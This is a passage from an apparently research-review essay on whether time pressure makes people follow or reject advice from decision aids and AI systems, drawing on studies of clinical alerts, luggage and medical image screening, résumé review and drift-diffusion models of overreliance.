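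The effect grew with experience. In a study of football predictions, 236 participants saw either 12 fast predictions or 12 slow ones. The fast predictions scored 0.44 points higher on the first match and 0.78 points higher on the last. Someone who uses the same aid every day might become more sensitive to its delays, although a dozen predictions in one sitting are weak evidence about months of use.

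The final study is the most relevant to compliance because participants had money at stake. Two hundred people saw predictions for 12 upcoming football matches, each with a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three predictions as their own and received a bonus of 5 pence for each that was correct. Fast predictions accounted for 63.5% of their choices. The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so speed did not indicate which predictions were better.

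The experiments changed different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues. A person waiting for a slow system has extra time to think and also learns that the system is slow. Efendić and colleagues gave participants that information without the extra time. Cao and colleagues varied how long people had to weigh a suggestion, which does not require a slow AI. People could distrust a slow algorithm and still benefit from time to consider its advice.

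An experimenter could separate the two influences by making everyone wait equally long, but telling half of them that the algorithm was working and the other half that the delay was a fixed part of the procedure. If both groups used the advice in the same way, the time itself would probably be responsible. Giving a third group a distracting puzzle during the wait would test whether people need to spend that time thinking about the task.

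Both papers also were written before chatbots that take time to reason became common. People who have learned that a longer pause can bring a better answer may no longer see slowness as a fault. Efendić and colleagues' explanation would allow for this, since they expect slow answers to seem better when people think the task is hard for the machine.

### Doctors who fall behind schedule

Medical records systems show doctors drug interaction warnings, vaccination reminders and other recommendations during appointments. Doctors reject many of them, sometimes for good reasons. If they reject more when short of time, then more time may go with more compliance at work, the opposite of the result in the joke experiment.

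For *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006) sent a questionnaire to all 225 adult primary care physicians at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, a health organisation based in Portland, Oregon, and 110 replied. Of these doctors, 80% reported that running late made them less likely to accept an alert. Most had this problem, since 84% ran more than 20 minutes late at least some of the time.

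Yet doctors who were often behind schedule did not report accepting fewer alerts overall than those who were seldom behind. The paper's discussion refers to a strong correlation between being behind and accepting safety alerts, but its results section reports no difference for any type of alert.

Both answers could still be true. Suppose doctors accept 60% of alerts when running on time and 50% when running late. A doctor who runs late half the time would accept 55% overall, and one who runs late a tenth of the time would accept 59%. The questionnaire measured acceptance on a five-point scale from "never" to "always", which could easily miss a difference of four percentage points.

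Doctors may also have been wrong about their own behaviour. They rated their acceptance at about 3.5, halfway between "some of the time" and "most of the time", but earlier reports that Sittig and colleagues cite found that clinicians overrode or ignored 54% to 91% of such suggestions. Doctors may remember the alerts they acted on better than the ones they dismissed, or may blame a lack of time for rejecting alerts they did not find useful.

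*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used computer records instead of self-reports. It examined how 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners in and around New York City responded to about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. The system counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders.

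The amount of work, measured by patient visits per year, had no detectable effect on how often clinicians accepted reminders. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and so roughly half as high with two more. It was also 10% lower for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

These findings are only indirect evidence about time pressure, which Ancker and colleagues could not measure. The number of annual visits is a poor substitute because a full-time doctor may see twice as many patients as a part-time colleague without having less time for each. Reminders per visit may be a better measure. In a 20-minute appointment, a doctor with six reminders has less time for each than a doctor with two. But the doctor with six may also get more irrelevant reminders, and so have reason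 to reject more of them even with unlimited time.

Boredom with familiar messages does not seem to explain the pattern. The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. It probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

The drug alerts provide little evidence on whether time pressure makes people ignore recommendations more. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the alerts, so acceptance could hardly have fallen further.

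### When following the advice is extra work

An officer who accepts "same person" can move on to the next traveller, but a doctor who accepts a reminder often has more to do, such as ordering a test or persuading a reluctant patient. In the survey by Sittig and colleagues, 59% of doctors said they were less likely to accept a health maintenance reminder when the patient had come with an acute problem, while 9% said they were more likely to. Even a correct reminder adds work to an appointment the patient made for something else.

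The earlier reasoning about the cost of checking also applies here, with a different result. Following a recommendation is worthwhile if:

benefit of following > extra seconds needed to follow × cost of a second

Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to discuss and give a vaccination but two seconds to dismiss the reminder, so following the reminder takes 178 extra seconds. If the doctor values the vaccination at $10 and a second of time at 3 cents, the extra time costs $5.34 and the vaccination is worth giving. When the waiting room fills up and a second is worth 8 cents, the extra time costs $14.24 and the doctor puts the vaccination off. The same increase in time pressure has the opposite effect on the warehouse worker in the earlier example, who saved 20 seconds per item by complying.

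The best evidence that extra work discourages compliance comes from studies of written clinical guidelines, not computer recommendations. Guidelines, unlike a decision aid, usually have to be remembered, although hurried people can forget even a tool on their own screen, as some of the missile planners did. The studies below are therefore evidence about the effort of following advice in general.

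In *Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence*, Van den Berg, de Bakker and colleagues (2009) checked 170,677 decisions by 130 general practitioners in the Netherlands against 41 recommendations from national guidelines, using data collected between 2000 and 2002. Three practising doctors judged whether following each recommendation would lengthen the appointment, shorten it or do neither.

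Doctors were much less likely to follow recommendations that took extra time. Compared with recommendations that neither took nor saved time, the odds of following were 0.46 times as high for time-consuming recommendations and 1.55 times as high for time-saving ones. If doctors followed 60% of the neutral recommendations, they would follow about 41% of the time-consuming ones and 70% of the time-saving ones.

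Doctors with more consultations per week, however, followed the guidelines about as often as those with fewer, and were no more likely to avoid the time-consuming recommendations. If doctors avoided this work because they lacked time, the busiest should have avoided it most. Doctors who were more satisfied with their available time even followed the guidelines very slightly less often. Perhaps everyone dislikes extra work, or the time-consuming recommendations had other drawbacks that the study did not measure.

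The measure of workload may also have hidden an effect. Van den Berg and colleagues treated workload as a fixed characteristic of each doctor, so they could not compare the same doctor's decisions on busy and quiet days. A doctor who chooses to see many patients may be quick or well organised rather than pressed for time.

Following advice can be extra work even when the advice is to do nothing. The Dutch guideline on acute sore throats, for example, advised against antibiotics, but writing a prescription is often quicker than explaining to a patient why they will not get one. *Management of respiratory tract infections in young children*, an interview study from 2017, found that family doctors in clinics with little time would write a prescription instead of educating the child's parents. One said, "Time constraints, you know, force GPs to dish them out." Others were more likely to prescribe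 antibiotics in the last session on a Friday, when they could not see the child again until Monday. The weekend adds a medical reason to be cautious, so time pressure does not explain all of this prescribing.

In *Physicians under Pressure*, Allen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2022) followed the same doctors as their circumstances changed, using surveys of up to 1,072 general practitioners in England and prescribing records from 2010 to 2017. They measured the share of antibiotics that were broad-spectrum, meaning that they act against many kinds of bacteria. These are usually quicker to prescribe because doctors can do so without first testing which bacterium is responsible. But health authorities discourage their use because it encourages bacteria to become resistant.

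When doctors reported more pressure, broad-spectrum drugs made up a larger share of their practices' antibiotic prescriptions. The average increase was 0.291 percentage points, or 6.4% of the usual share, which was 4.54% in 2017. For every 1,000 antibiotic prescriptions, a practice would have prescribed a broad-spectrum drug about 48 times instead of 45.

The 6.4% figure averages six measures of pressure, only some of which concern time. Demands from patients had the largest estimated effect. The estimate for "insufficient time" was smaller, at 0.187 percentage points, and not statistically significant. The result is therefore better evidence that pressure in general reduces adherence to guidelines than that lack of time does.

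The study was also observational, and a local outbreak of serious infections could both increase the demands on doctors and justify stronger drugs. The prescribing records covered whole practices, while the surveys covered individual doctors, so the figures cannot show whether the doctors who felt pressed wrote the extra prescriptions. Allen and colleagues gave more weight to smaller practices for this reason. They found no significant link in practices with more than ten doctors.

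A doctor who departs from a guideline to save time may not be making a mistake. Allen and colleagues point out that the time saved can go to other patients, and the benefit to them might outweigh the harm from a few extra broad-spectrum prescriptions. They measured neither the benefit nor the harm, so their data cannot show whether the hurried doctors' patients were better or worse off as a group.

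## The view that time alone has no steady effect on compliance

The drone and joke experiments suggest that people comply more when short of time, and the spatial reasoning experiments suggest that they comply less. In other researchers' experiments, hurried people generally made more mistakes, but the aid seemed to influence them about as much as it influenced people with more time.

"No steady effect" could mean that time pressure hardly changes compliance, or that it raises compliance in some tasks and lowers it in others. Large experiments that repeatedly found almost no difference would be good evidence that the effect is close to zero, but small experiments with unclear results would not, because they can easily miss a real effect.

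### Effects that add up and effects that interact

Suppose security officers check bags with and without an aid, and with plenty of time or very little. These invented figures show the percentage of bags they judge correctly:

| | Plenty of time | Little time | Cost of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the effects add up** | | | |
| Without the aid | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| With the aid | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
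| **If the effects interact** | | | |
| Without the aid | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| With the aid | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

If the effects are additive, the aid raises every officer's score by 10 points and hurrying lowers it by 10. If they interact, the aid raises scores by 10 points for officers with plenty of time and by 18 for hurried ones.

Researchers look for an interaction because hurried people search worse even without an aid. A drop in accuracy with the aid therefore does not by itself mean that they are using it differently.

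*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment with simulated uncrewed vehicles in which the effects of time pressure and transparency seem to be additive. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had less time and more accurately when the system was more transparent, but greater transparency did not offset the harm from time pressure.

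### Screening luggage in five seconds

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested whether the effect of an aid depended on time pressure. They showed X-ray images of bags to 45 people with no screening experience. Half the images contained a gun or a knife. One group had 5 seconds for each bag and the other had 10, and everyone checked 120 bags with the aid and 120 without it.

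Before each image appeared, the aid showed a red circle for a threat or a green one for no threat. It classified 85% of the bags correctly. In every 60 bags, it gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

The researchers also measured how thoroughly participants searched. They showed the whole image for a fifth of a second, then covered it and let participants uncover a small area at a time with the mouse.

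Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly when they had 10 seconds and 83.7% when they had 5, so the shorter limit made the task harder. Hurried participants uncovered the image faster but gave up sooner on bags without a weapon. People also gave up sooner on those bags when they had the aid, and they were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

Time pressure did not significantly change the aid's effect on accuracy, response time, or how much of the image people searched. Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried participants depended on the aid more.

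The study did not report how often people followed the advice, so compliance has to be inferred from other measures. The most useful is how willing people were to declare a threat, because an aid that gives many false alarms should make people who depend on it more willing to do so. The aid had this effect, but the effect was not significantly stronger in the 5-second group.

The scoring could have hidden some compliance, because running out of time counted as answering "no threat". A participant who saw a red circle but was still searching at the deadline was therefore scored as rejecting the warning, although they might have accepted it a second later.

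Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from those of Rice's group. The earlier experiments put people under much stronger time pressure. The luggage task was not very difficult, and *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) had found that complying under pressure helps less when targets are easy to find. Participants also did better without the aid than with it, so they had good reason not to depend on it.

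The last reason applies mainly to the participants with 10 seconds, who would have lost about five percentage points of accuracy by accepting every recommendation. Those with 5 seconds were slightly less accurate than the aid, so they would have gained about one point by complying, but they may not have noticed such a small benefit.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate interaction. After exclusions, the 10-second group had 24 people and the 5-second group had 21. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large, but only a little over a one in three chance of detecting a medium difference of 0.5 standard deviations. Hua and colleagues calculated that they needed 126 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium interaction in their face-matching experiment.

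### Medical images and a highly reliable aid

Rieger and colleagues did not know whether a more accurate aid would have changed their result. Rieger and Manzey (2020) had already compared a good aid with a poor one in luggage screening. They then used a highly reliable aid in two experiments on searching medical images, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024.

Time pressure made people less accurate when they searched the medical images without the aid, but not when they had it. This interaction could mean that hurried people complied more. Participants also searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which Hua and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater reliance.

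Searching less is weak evidence, however, since hurried people search less even without an aid. An aid can also reduce the harm from time pressure when people comply no more than before. Suppose a person accepts a fixed share of recommendations without looking at the image, and judges the rest alone:

accuracy with the aid = share accepted × aid's accuracy + share judged alone × person's accuracy

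If the aid is right 95% of the time, and the person is right 90% of the time when unhurried and 80% when hurried, accepting half the recommendations gives these results:

- **Unhurried:** 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 90% = 92.5%
- **Hurried:** 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

Hurrying lowers this person's accuracy by 10 percentage points without the aid but by only 5 with it, even though they accept half the recommendations whether or not they are hurried. To keep their accuracy at 92.5% when hurried, they would have to accept about 83% of recommendations.

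If the aid in the medical experiments removed all the harm from time pressure, compliance probably rose. But if it removed only some of the harm and the experiments were too small to detect the rest, compliance may not have changed.

Participants using the aid always did worse than the aid would have done alone, so even the hurried ones must have overruled it too often. Rice's hurried participants, by contrast, did at least as well as their aid.

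### Reading résumés without a time limit

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) took up the question of time because participants complained. Students played the part of a recruiter and decided whether applicants met the criteria for a job. Each student read 16 two-page résumés, and most students received advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was right for three-quarters of the résumés.

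Some students also saw highlighting meant to explain the AI's advice, but it did not help them notice when the advice was wrong. Many said the 60-second limit per résumé had put them under pressure, so Cecil and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students and no time limit to see whether the explanations would help people who had time to study them.

An earlier experiment in the same series had a 45-second limit, though half the advice in that one supposedly came from a human colleague. There were only two possible answers for each résumé, so the accuracy figures also show how often students followed the advice:

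| Time per résumé | Students | Correct without advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 370 | 68% | 73% | 42% | 65% |
| 60 seconds | 328 | 71% | 78% | 39% | 69% |
| No limit | 143 | 73% | 77% | 38% | 67% |

The agreement rate was about one percentage point higher with the 60-second limit than with no limit. Treating every decision as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −1 to 4 points. An interval that accounted for each student making 16 decisions would be somewhat wider, but a large effect of this limit seems unlikely.

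The 60-second limit may have been too long to matter. Without advice, students were only about two points less accurate with the limit than with unlimited time. In the luggage experiment, the shorter limit lowered accuracy by nearly seven points. Cecil and colleagues also did not randomly assign students to the limited and unlimited versions, so differences between the two groups could have hidden or created an effect. They called for more research on time pressure.

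The students with 45 seconds followed right advice less often than the other groups and wrong advice slightly more often. If the shorter time was responsible, it made them worse at telling good advice from bad without making them more compliant overall. The results could also be due to the supposed human colleague or the different group of students.

### A bonus for answering in time

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) combined time pressure with different kinds of explanation. In the latest version (2025), 302 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, using a judgement-first procedure. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them, but did not tell participants how accurate it was.

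Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules:

- **Ordinary bonus:** 50 cents for each correct answer.
- **Threatened loss:** the same bonus, but participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- **Time limit:** 50 cents for each correct answer given within 30 seconds.

One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, in fewer than 50 words, so its explanations were not a real account of how the AI had decided.

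The time limit significantly affected how people used the advice only in the group with ChatGPT's explanations. Under the limit, people in this group switched from a wrong first answer less often when the AI was right, and gave up a right first answer more often when the AI was wrong. With the ordinary bonus, this group had used the advice better than the others, so its use of the advice had more room to get worse.

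The time limit did not clearly help any group. The group with highlighting seemed to make better use of correct advice when they risked losing money, but this improvement was not statistically significant and was unrelated to time.

Haduong and Smith believe that hurried participants relied heavily on the AI. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But the two changes in the ChatGPT group have opposite effects on compliance. Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI about 20 reviews, and the AI is right about 10 of them. If the time limit reduces switches to right answers from 5 to 4 and increases switches to wrong answers from 3 to 4, the participant still switches 8 times out of 20, so compliance stays the same even though they use the advice less well.

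Weak time pressure does not seem to explain the lack of a clear effect in the other two groups. Participants took about 20 seconds per review with a limit and about 30 seconds without one, so they hurried even though the limit would have let most of them work at their usual pace. The more serious problem is that each participant judged only eight reviews under each rule and could switch only if their first answer disagreed with the AI's. A person might have had just one or two chances to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, which makes the results very noisy.

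### Null results that did not last

Some researchers who at first found no significant effect found one later. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's recommendation before answering gave the same answer as the AI in 51% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, and in 56% when there were timers on the screen. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), which might suggest that time pressure had no effect.

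But in the first experiment, the pressure carried over into the untimed shifts. In the second experiment, which used separate groups, overreliance on advice shown first was significantly higher under time pressure (p = 0.008). Even in the first experiment, all three groups with AI help had overreliance rates five or six points higher in the timed shifts, as we would expect from a small effect if some of the pressure had carried over.

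Hua and colleagues also began with a large experiment whose results went in the expected direction but were not statistically significant. They thought the faces had been too easy. Someone who already gives the right answer alone will usually agree with an accurate system, and so has little room to comply more when hurried. The researchers later found a significant effect with a harder set of faces.

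Researchers who change an experiment until it produces the result they want can get a false positive. But both teams had specific reasons for their changes and reported the first result as well as the second. Hua and colleagues had also registered their plans for both experiments before collecting data.

Sample size matters less when each person works both with and without time pressure, because differences between people then add less noise. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with only 28 participants, found that reliance on AI advice increased significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale of how far people moved towards the advice.

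A real effect would also produce a mixture of significant and non-significant results if most experiments were small. If time pressure had a medium effect everywhere, and every experiment were the size of the luggage study, only about four in ten would give a significant result. Counting significant results is therefore a poor way to judge whether an effect exists.

The résumé experiments provide the best evidence against a large effect, but only for a mild time limit. The luggage experiment used stronger time pressure, but it had too few participants and its aid gave them little reason to comply. An experimenter would need about 390 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

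Small effects can still matter when people use an aid constantly. If a facial recognition system gave officers 1,000 wrong answers a year, a rise of five percentage points in overreliance would lead them to accept 50 more of those errors.

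## Whether the time is short before or after the recommendation is seen

Part of the disagreement may come from whether participants had already given their own answer when time ran short. In Rice's drone task, participants had the aid's verdict while they were deciding, and they followed it more when hurried. In Cao and colleagues' tasks, participants had already answered on their own, and they followed the AI less when they had little time to revise their answer.

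Both results would follow if hurried people tend to keep the first answer they have. Time pressure would then raise compliance when the aid's advice comes first and lower it when people make their own judgement first. If the passport officer's screen shows "same person" before the officer looks at the traveller, and a long queue leaves two seconds to decide, the officer will probably accept it. If the officer has already decided, as in the earlier example, the officer will probably keep their own answer under the same time limit.

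Swaroop and colleagues give a reason to expect time pressure to increase compliance when the recommendation comes first. They treat the recommendation as an anchor, a first piece of information that pulls later judgements towards it. People move away from an anchor by thinking, and they may stop too soon when hurried.

### A head start in a simple model of choice

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers evidence bit by bit, some of it misleading, until the total reaches one of two boundaries. The person then gives the answer that belongs to that boundary. A study of people who accepted or rejected advice about X-rays, by van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, used a related model with the same three main parts:

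- **The rate** is how fast the evidence builds up, on average, towards one answer.
- **The boundaries** set how much evidence the person wants before answering. Wide boundaries make for slow, accurate answers.
- **The starting point** is where the total stands before any evidence comes in. A person who leans towards one answer starts closer to its boundary.

A hurried person settles for less evidence, so the boundaries are closer together. The probability that the person ends up at the aid's answer is:

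P(follow) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Here a is the distance between the boundaries, and z is the starting point, measured from the boundary for the answer the aid rejects. The evidence for the aid's answer is v, which is negative if the evidence favours the other answer. The formula fixes the amount of noise in the evidence at 1.

Suppose the evidence favours the correct answer with a strength of 1, so v is 1 when the advice is right and −1 when it is wrong. Someone with no initial leaning starts halfway between the boundaries and, without any aid, is right 88% of the time when unhurried (a = 2) and 73% when hurried (a = 1).

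Now suppose that whichever answer comes first gives the person a head start of 0.3 towards it. An unhurried person who has just read a wrong recommendation starts at 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and follows it with this probability:

(1 − e^2.6) / (1 − e^4) = 23%

A hurried person starts at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and follows the same wrong recommendation 62% of the time:

| What the person has first | The advice is | Follows it, unhurried | Follows it, hurried |
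|---|---|---|---|
| The advice | Right | 94% | 92% |
| The advice | Wrong | 23% | 62% |
| Their own wrong answer | Right | 77% | 38% |
| Their own right answer | Wrong | 6% | 8% |

These numbers only illustrate the pattern and are not fitted to data. The head start is the same size for everyone, but it covers 30% of the distance from the midpoint to the boundary for the unhurried person and 60% for the hurried person, whose boundaries are closer.

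Hurrying makes little difference when the answer a person starts with is right, because the evidence and the head start both favour it. When that answer is wrong, people abandon it 77% of the time if unhurried but only 38% of the time if hurried, whether it came from the aid or was their own. Keeping the wrong answer is overreliance if it came from the aid and underreliance if it was the person's own.

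A little evidence suggests that earlier decisions act as a head start. *Residual Information of Previous Decision Affects Evidence Accumulation in Current Decision* (2016) fitted drift-diffusion models to a series of judgements about motion. A model in which the previous decision shifted the starting point fitted the data better than one that ignored it. That decision was about an earlier display, however, so the result may not carry over to someone who judges the same face twice. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes that people who are used to fluent AI output similarly start very close to accepting it, but this still needs testing.

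### Hurrying the first answer or the final one

In a judgement-first procedure, time can be short before the recommendation appears, after it appears, or both, and the model gives different results for each case. The figures below are for correct advice and assume that people start with no leaning before their first answer, keep that answer if the aid agrees, and weigh fresh evidence of the same strength if it disagrees.

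| Which answer the person hurries | First answer is wrong | Switches if it is wrong | Switches, as a share of all cases | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | 77% | 9% | 97% |
| First answer only | 27% | 77% | 21% | 94% |
| Final answer only | 12% | 38% | 5% | 93% |
| Both | 27% | 38% | 10% | 83% |

People who hurry their first answer make more mistakes, so they disagree with a good aid more often and have more occasions to switch to its answer. People who hurry their final answer switch less. If they hurry both, the two effects nearly cancel out, and an experimenter could find that they switch as often as people with plenty of time, even though their final accuracy has fallen from 97% to 83%.

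Time pressure therefore does not always lower compliance when people answer first. Hua and colleagues found more switching in a judgement-first procedure when they shortened only the time people had to view the faces before their first answer. In Cao and colleagues' tasks, only the time allowed for the final answer had a fairly consistent effect.

The hotel review experiment by Haduong and Smith partly fits the model. In the group with ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit led to fewer switches to right advice and more switches to wrong advice (last two rows of the first table). But the other two groups showed neither change clearly, and the model does not explain why the type of explanation should matter.

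In van der Vegt and colleagues' search engine experiment, participants who felt hurried showed the same two changes, though a search engine is only loosely comparable to a decision aid.

Response times in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another judgement-first experiment, also suggest that the time after the advice matters most. How long participants spent on their first belief did not predict whether they changed it after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who took longer after seeing the recommendation were more likely to change their belief, and changed it more. But the researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because participants answered with a slider, and deciding to move it itself takes time.

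In the joke experiment, participants chose when to ask for the algorithm's suggestion. A hurried person might ask for it at once, while someone with more time might pick a joke first and then compare. Time pressure could therefore change the time people have for advice and judgement and also which comes first, but experiments that fix the order cannot detect the change in order.

### Luggage screening with the advice before or after inspection

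Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, compared the two orders in two laboratory experiments. Participants looked for threats in X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds for others. Each participant had either no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid's advice appeared before participants inspected the image. In the second, it appeared afterwards, and participants then made their final decision.

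When the advice came first, time pressure made people perform worse whether or not they had an aid. When the advice came after they had inspected the image, time pressure worsened performance only for people without an aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if people assess the image before they see the advice.

The second experiment fits the model well. The time limit applied to the inspection, which ended before the advice appeared, so participants mainly rushed their first impression. In the illustration, rushing only the first answer lowers accuracy from 88% to 73% without an aid, but only from 97% to 94% when correct advice follows.

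The results of the first experiment do not fit the model well. A head start from a highly reliable aid should have protected hurried participants, because such an aid usually points to the right answer. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the head-start figures give an accuracy of 93% for unhurried people and 90% for hurried ones, a loss of 3 points compared with 15 without an aid. But Rieger and Manzey found no such protection.

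They measured performance rather than how often people followed the advice, so compliance may still have risen a little. A large rise seems unlikely, however, because hurried participants who relied heavily on a very good aid would have performed about as well as the aid. The 2021 luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, which also showed the advice first, likewise found no sign that hurried people depended on it more.

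People also did not make the best use of advice that came after their inspection. In both experiments, participants with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, and time pressure never improved their overall performance.

### Logic puzzles with the advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders in one experiment and assigned participants to them at random, which makes the comparison fairer. Each puzzle gave a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules, such as one that allowed a medicine only for aliens with certain symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but second-best one in 20%, and a wrong one in the other 20%. It also named a symptom that supported its choice.

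In the timed groups, participants who answered first had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider after they saw the advice. The second experiment gave these results:

| | Untimed | Timed |
|---|---|---|
| **Overreliance** | | |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Judgement first | 36% | 44% |
| **Seconds per puzzle** | | |
| Advice first | 76 | 41 |
| Judgement first | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure increased overreliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came first and by 8 points when participants answered first. Only the 18-point increase was clearly significant. Participants who saw the advice first also saved more time, as one would expect if they thought less for themselves.

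The 10-point difference between the two increases is less certain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −7 to 27 points based on the standard errors that Swaroop and colleagues report. In their first experiment, which had carry-over between shifts, overreliance rose by about 5 points in both orders. Together, the experiments are good evidence that hurried people overrely on advice they see first, but weaker evidence that the order changes the effect of time pressure.

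The smaller increase in the judgement-first group does not contradict the model, because the overreliance rate includes answers that matched the wrong advice but that participants had reached on their own. People make more mistakes when hurried, and the average score in the group without AI help fell from 66% to 51%. If people hurry both answers in the illustration, overreliance measured this way rises from 17% to 33%, even though they are barely more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice.

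The model also implies that time pressure should barely change how often people follow correct advice. Swaroop and colleagues did not report this separately, but their accuracy scores, which gave half credit for a second-best medicine, allow a rough check. If all the extra overreliance in the advice-first group had replaced best answers, and wrong and second-best recommendations had contributed equally to it, the average score would have fallen by about 5 points. It fell by 3, from 77% to 74%, so participants probably did not get much worse at the puzzles where the AI was right.

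One group's results do not fit the model, which would predict more overreliance with timers. Participants in this group got no help on some puzzles, advice first on others and advice after a first answer on the rest, in random order. Their overreliance was 50% without timers and 44% with them. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people rely more on advice they get only some of the time. Without timers, these participants overrelied on advice shown first more than the people who always saw it first, so time pressure may have had less room to increase their overreliance.

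#### People who overrely early and late

Participants' tendency to overrely was also fairly stable. Swaroop and colleagues split participants evenly into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. In the second experiment, a participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. In the first experiment, behaviour in the opening shift predicted behaviour in later shifts only when the opening shift was timed. Participants who started without a timer may have changed how they worked once they felt the time pressure, but this comparison included only 41 of them.

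In the model, these differences could mean that advice gives some people a bigger head start than others, so the same deadline would affect those people more. With a head start of 0.1, hurrying raises the share of wrong recommendations a person follows from 15% to 36%. With a head start of 0.5, it raises the share from 36% to 100%, because the advice alone is enough to reach the boundary when the person hurries.

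But people who overrelied more were also faster on average, so they may have wanted less evidence before answering. Personality questions did little to predict who would overrely. People who scored higher on questions about performing under time pressure seemed to overrely more when hurried, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

An exploratory analysis of the participants who got a mixture of help suggests that the order of advice and answer matters most for people who overrely on advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this group scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same in both orders and were quicker when they saw the advice first. Each comparison covers only part of one group, so a new experiment would need to confirm these results.

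#### A first answer two weeks old

A first answer may stop protecting people from the advice if they gave that answer long before seeing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in each image without help, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. By then they had probably forgotten most of their first answers, so in effect they saw the advice first. They relied more on the AI under time pressure, as the head-start account predicts.

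The AI's figure influenced the pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did, and time pressure strengthened its influence. Pathologists did not give up accurate estimates for inaccurate advice more often under time pressure, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth than without it.

### Advice as an adviser or as a trigger

People may treat advice as one more piece of evidence rather than start out leaning toward it. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) reports an air traffic experiment in which 24 people judged whether pairs of aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy was 94% when the aid was right, compared with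 89% on similar cases without it, and fell to 73% when the aid was wrong.

Strickland and colleagues used a model in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, and the first to reach its threshold determines the person's answer. Advice can affect this process in two ways. It can make evidence for the recommended answer build up faster, perhaps so fast that the person responds without taking in anything about the aircraft. Or it can make evidence for the opposite answer build up more slowly, in which case the person still has to look at the aircraft before responding.

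According to the model, participants mainly slowed down the opposite answer. They had a financial reason to be careful, because accepting a wrong recommendation cost nine times as much as other errors. In a block of 600 decisions, someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 540 times and wrong 60 times, and the penalties for those 60 errors would have cancelled the whole bonus. The researchers did not tell participants the exact weights but warned them that accepting wrong advice would cost them much more.

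A later experiment, *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), compared an aid that was 75% reliable with one that was 95% reliable. Participants treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser, but treated the more reliable one more like a trigger, in that its advice itself added to the evidence for a response. People who trusted the aid more also treated it more like a trigger. When participants answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matching cases without an aid.

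The air traffic experiments did not compare hurried with unhurried people. In the 2021 experiment, everyone had up to eight seconds for each decision. But how people use advice affects what time pressure should do to compliance. A rough way to represent advice as evidence in the drift-diffusion model is to drop the head start and add 0.4 to the evidence for the recommended answer. The evidence for that answer then has a strength of 1.4 when the advice is right and −0.6 when it is wrong:

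| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice as a head start** | | |
| Follows right advice | 94% | 92% |
| Follows wrong advice | 23% | 62% |
| **Advice as extra evidence** | | |
| Follows right advice | 94% | 80% |
| Follows wrong advice | 23% | 35% |

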